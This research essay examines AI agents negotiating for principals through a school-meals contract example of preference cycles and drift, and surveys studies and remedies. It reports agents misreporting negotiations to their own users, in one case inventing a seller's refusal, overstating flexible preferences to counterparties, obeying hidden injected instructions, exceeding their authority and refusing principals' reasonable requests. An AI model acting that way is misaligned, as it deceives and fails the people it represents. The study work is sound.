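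All these swaps are easy to reverse while the contract is a draft. Once the supplier has opened the local kitchen and hired 40 people, replacing it with vans means dismissing them. The departments may well think that worse than never having hired them, in which case the second revision would fail.

The supplier also has to profit from the loop. If a meal costs $4 and the school year has 190 days, ten meals a day are worth $7,600 a year and the whole loop is worth $22,800. A supplier whose lawyers charge $10,000 per revision would lose money in the first year, but one that uses its own model to draft revisions for a few dollars would make a profit. Cheap negotiation therefore makes small cycles worth exploiting.

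### Who is harmed

The city pays the same price for fewer meals, so the principal is worse off. The 30 children who lose their meals are third parties with no say in the negotiation. The agent also loses by its own standards, because it ends with a contract it ranks below one it could have kept.

These harms don't always occur together. If the supplier reduced its price by the cost of the missing meals, the city's budget would be unaffected, but the children would still lose their meals. If the agent stopped after the first revision, it would lose nothing by its own standards and two departments would be pleased, but ten children would lose their meals and the kitchen staff would lose their safer machines.

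The model may also have its own ranking. Suppose it ranks worker safety first when nobody gives it a role. The first revision then gives the city what it wanted but makes things worse by the model's own stated values. This is normal when an agent works for someone else, and the city could reasonably complain if the agent had done otherwise. An evaluation should therefore specify whose ranking it uses to measure a loss.

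### Drifting into a worse agreement

The city could end up with the same contract even if nobody were trying to exploit it. Suppose the departments take turns reviewing the contract, and each review uses up enough of the meals budget to pay for ten free meals a day. Employment proposes the local kitchen, and Environment agrees. At the next review, Environment proposes electric vans, and Health agrees. Health then proposes safer machines, and Employment agrees. Every proposal is sincere and has a majority, but the city again loses 30 free meals a day.

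A model that handles each review in a new session could easily miss this. It would see only the current contract and the proposed change, and it would compare the two correctly.

Drift doesn't require a cycle. If a reviewer treats a 1% cut in free meals as negligible and accepts one in each of ten reviews, 1,000 meals fall to about 904, though no single cut looks serious. The reviewer's mistake is measuring each cut against the latest draft instead of the first.

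### What negotiating agents have lost so far

Companies already sell agents that deal with other people on a customer's behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives examples such as Pine AI (Li's employer), which negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) adds systems that buy goods and book reservations, and lists knowing when to concede among the skills such agents need.

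The most realistic experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week. After a short interview with each person, the agents negotiated without further human involvement. In the run used for the real exchange of goods, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In two other runs, the experimenters randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Participants didn't notice the difference, and rated deals by the two models almost equally fair. They were volunteers trading with colleagues, so we can't infer much from the experiment about hostile counterparties, but it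 shows that people may not realise their agent has done badly.

Agents also make concessions without getting anything in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some trials, they gave one side a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. The informed models used this information accurately in their reasoning but didn't benefit from it. When only the seller was informed, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, while the seller's fell by 0.044. Sampling error could explain the seller's fall, but there was no sign of a gain. The first price proposed predicted the final price much better than either side's priorities did.

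A supplier using a model like these might know the city's preferences and still fail to exploit them. That offers limited comfort, because the models are from 2025 and the supplier could use a simple script to make the three offers.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested whether 17 open-weight models kept to the duties that a human agent owes a principal. The models negotiated refunds, bills, rents and sales against a programmed counterparty. In 48% of the agreements they reached, they accepted terms below the principal's limit, exceeded their authority or revealed something confidential. With one exception, the models revealed the limit much more often than they settled below it, and disclosure rates ranged from 2% to 80% of negotiations. For two models, Liu added a sentence disclosing the limit to the agent's first message. In cases where the negotiation led to a deal both with and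 without this sentence, and the model hadn't already revealed the limit itself, the principal lost about 0.3 of the gain a faithful agent could have achieved.

The losses in this experiment are close to a worst case because the counterparty always exploited a disclosed limit, which current models often fail to do. Liu didn't test the leading proprietary models, which may disclose their limits less often.

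Compliance also caused losses. When the counterparty's message contained a hidden instruction, such as a fake check asking for a passport number, models obeyed it in 5% to 57% of cases. Li and Shi attribute giving in under pressure to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to defer to whoever is speaking. An agent that talks mostly to the counterparty may therefore start trying to please the counterparty instead of its principal. In Li and Shi's own tests of 13 models, nine harmed the principal in fewer than 20% of trials. Three did so in more than half, mainly by refusing the principal's reasonable requests.

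Liu's experiment also showed something close to the drift in the school-meals contract. Partway through some negotiations, the principal raised the minimum it would accept. 13% of the agreements that models reached afterwards met the old minimum but not the new one.

The losses in these studies come from weaker models, disclosure, unreturned concessions, outdated instructions and compliance. None of the studies traces a loss to a preference cycle, but they weren't designed to find one. Both Liu and Cosentino et al. gave each side a fixed way of scoring deals and ended the negotiation once the parties agreed, so nobody could reopen the terms and lead an agent back to where it started.

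A longer-running market would be more informative. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates 100 agents buying and selling second-hand goods on a platform that records who owns each item over 30 simulated days. A researcher could search records like these for goods that an agent sold and later bought back at a loss, then check whether the agent's preferences in fresh contexts predicted those trades. Second-hand goods are still a poor substitute for safety or jobs, because most of them have a market price that helps an agent compare them.

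### What each remedy would prevent

The city could give the agent a fixed ranking. With Health's ranking, the agent would keep the original contract. With Employment's, it would accept the local kitchen and stop there, and with Environment's it would continue to the electric vans. None of these outcomes is an own-standards loss, but the city would be letting one department overrule the other two. The city also can't rank everything in advance. Buchanan and Foster point out that a principal cannot specify her preferences for every unforeseen decision, so the model's defaults fill the gaps.

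An agent with a fixed ranking of values can still reveal that ranking while negotiating. If an agent buying machines for a city revealed how much the city cared about safety, the supplier could charge more for the safer machines.

With a record of past contracts, the agent could see that it had already held a better one. Keeping the record takes almost no effort, but it helps only if it is complete and the agent uses it. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The record also has to stay private, because a supplier who saw everything the city has given up would learn what else the city might concede.

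The agent could use the record to compare every offer with the original contract as well as the current one. It would accept the local kitchen with 990 meals, then refuse the vans with 980 because it ranks them below the original. This check would never stop an agent with transitive preferences from accepting an offer it prefers to its current contract, because a series of such changes can't leave it with a contract it ranks below the original.

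An agent that compares offers only with the starting point can still be exploited. Suppose the first draft had included none of the three commitments. The agent would prefer any of them to that draft, so the supplier could give it the safer machines and then take it through the whole cycle, with every offer passing the check. To prevent this, the agent has to compare each offer with every contract it has held, which is a history-based choice rule.

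Even this stricter check can block sensible decisions. If the agent chose the local kitchen and then learned that the site was contaminated, it might have good reason to give up another ten meals to get the safer machines back. The check would block that trade because the city once had the safer machines with all 1,000 meals. Someone at the city should be able to make an exception when the facts have changed.

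Limits on reopening settled terms would stop the loop by preventing the second or third revision, but they would also make mistakes harder to correct and give more power to whoever decides which term to settle first. A narrower rule would let the parties reopen a term but restore any concessions if they returned to an earlier commitment. Under this rule, a return to the safer machines would also restore the 30 meals. The supplier could still stop at the vans with 980 meals, so the city would also need the comparison with the original.

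Human approval may not catch the loss, because it depends on which versions people see. If the departments voted on each revision against the previous version, they would approve all three, just as the agent did. The loss becomes obvious only when someone compares the last contract with the first.

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models to measure the effect of involving the user. In the main version, a simulated user advised the agent before and during the negotiation and had to consent to the final deal. These agents earned 13.7% more on average than agents that had only written instructions. Most games involved a price or a sum of money. Two were more like the school-meals contract, with players dividing several kinds of goods that they valued differently, and in those games involving the user brought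 no clear gain.

A user who only gave replies like "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain. A user who gave real advice at the start and then became passive produced about half the gain. This suggests that the city would benefit more from discussing its priorities with the agent beforehand than from signing whatever the agent brought back.

The agents also sometimes misled their own users. In about 13% of negotiations with an active user, the agent gave its user information that contradicted what had happened in the negotiation or left out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one case, an agent pressed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, which the seller had never said. The users in Pan and colleagues' study couldn't see the conversation between the two agents, so they had no way to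 check. A city official should read the contracts rather than rely on the agent's summary.

Agents can also mislead the other side. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed requirement in 17% of negotiations with an active user, compared with 3% otherwise. One agent told the counterparty that a target was non-negotiable, although the user had called it "a strong target, not a hard minimum". If someone consulted an agent about a moral trade-off, it could similarly turn a tentative view into a fixed requirement.

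Requiring approval can prevent unauthorised deals if software enforces the requirement. Liu tested a guard that blocked binding steps without the required permission. It removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't reduce disclosure, because it didn't inspect messages. Liu also tried Li and Shi's loyalty instructions. These reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and the agent less often reached the right outcome without a breach. Liu tried these remedies on only one small model, so a more capable one might lose fewer deals.

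### Penalising incoherence in training

Andrews proposes training models to be more coherent before anyone uses them. The proposal relies on representation theorems, which show that a set of choices satisfies certain conditions exactly when some well-defined objective could explain it. A developer can therefore measure how far a model's answers are from satisfying these conditions and penalize that distance during training. The developer doesn't need a set of correct answers, because the penalty depends only on how the model's answers compare with each other. Chadwick and colleagues instead correct a model's answers after it has produced them.

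Andrews describes three penalties. The first applies to probabilities and equals the guaranteed betting profit that Andrews and Sarkar calculated for stock forecasts.

The second measure, which applies to purchases, is a penalty equal to the fraction by which we would have to shrink the buyer's budgets before her choices stopped contradicting each other. In Lanier and colleagues' example with two goods, the contradiction disappears once the $5 budgets shrink to $4, or 80% of their original size, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

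The third applies to choices among investments that pay different amounts in different circumstances, and tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain them all. It ignores comparisons between similar payoffs. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number e between 0 and 1. The penalty is 1 − E, where E is the largest e at which the choices are consistent.

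The second penalty would best suit the school-meals contract, with its prices for safety equipment, local jobs and free meals. But it can't be calculated from pairwise choices without prices, and neither can the money pump index. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their tests with improved versions of a statement could provide a training signal, which would come closer.

Andrews doesn't train a model with these penalties. He cites evidence that training can make forecasts more coherent, but moral choices may be harder to improve. A model could learn to answer synthetic problems consistently and still have cyclic preferences in a long negotiation, where its input includes its earlier concessions.

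His main caveat is that a model can satisfy every condition and still have beliefs and goals that "could be terrible". For example, an agent that gave up any number of free meals for a slightly lower price would be coherent. He therefore sees the penalties as a supplement to other methods of training and evaluation. Ajayi and colleagues similarly say that a trustworthy agent needs values that are reasonable as well as coherent.

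A developer also can't determine from the penalties which of the procurement agent's three comparisons to reverse, and that choice determines which department gets its favourite. Training would probably reverse whichever comparison was easiest to change, which may not be the one with the weakest justification.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The procurement agent has cyclic preferences because it gives equal weight to three departments' rankings, each of which is consistent. If the city forces it to adopt a single ranking, the agent becomes safer to use but no longer reflects the disagreement among the people it serves. A single person who is unsure how to weigh safety against jobs is in a similar position, since several rankings may seem reasonable to her. Some moral cycles may themselves be reasonable.

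Andrews allows for part of this concern. He notes that full expected utility theory rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Some people would want that preference in a system facing real uncertainty, and he suggests weaker conditions that permit it. He also acknowledges that some researchers dispute whether rational choice theory is the right standard for language models. He tests consistency only within a role, so his penalties wouldn't require agents for different departments to share a ranking.

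A developer could go further than Andrews proposes and train one ranking into a model that hundreds of cities use. Every city that hadn't decided how to weigh safety against jobs would then get the same trade-off, even if its residents would have chosen differently. If the model's choices were inconsistent, someone would at least have a reason to notice that the question is unsettled.

However, the city can respect the departments' disagreement without accepting the cycle. If the agent awards points for each department's first and second choices, the three commitments tie, so it won't give up any meals to switch between them. It still uses the same rankings and favours no department, but the supplier can't exploit it.

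The drawback is that whoever writes the first draft decides which commitment the city gets. Health would be happy with the safer machines, but Environment could fairly complain that the agent had kept the draft just because the options were tied. The departments could settle the matter by talking to each other or by taking turns over successive contracts. Until then, comparing each offer with every contract the city has held would protect the free meals.
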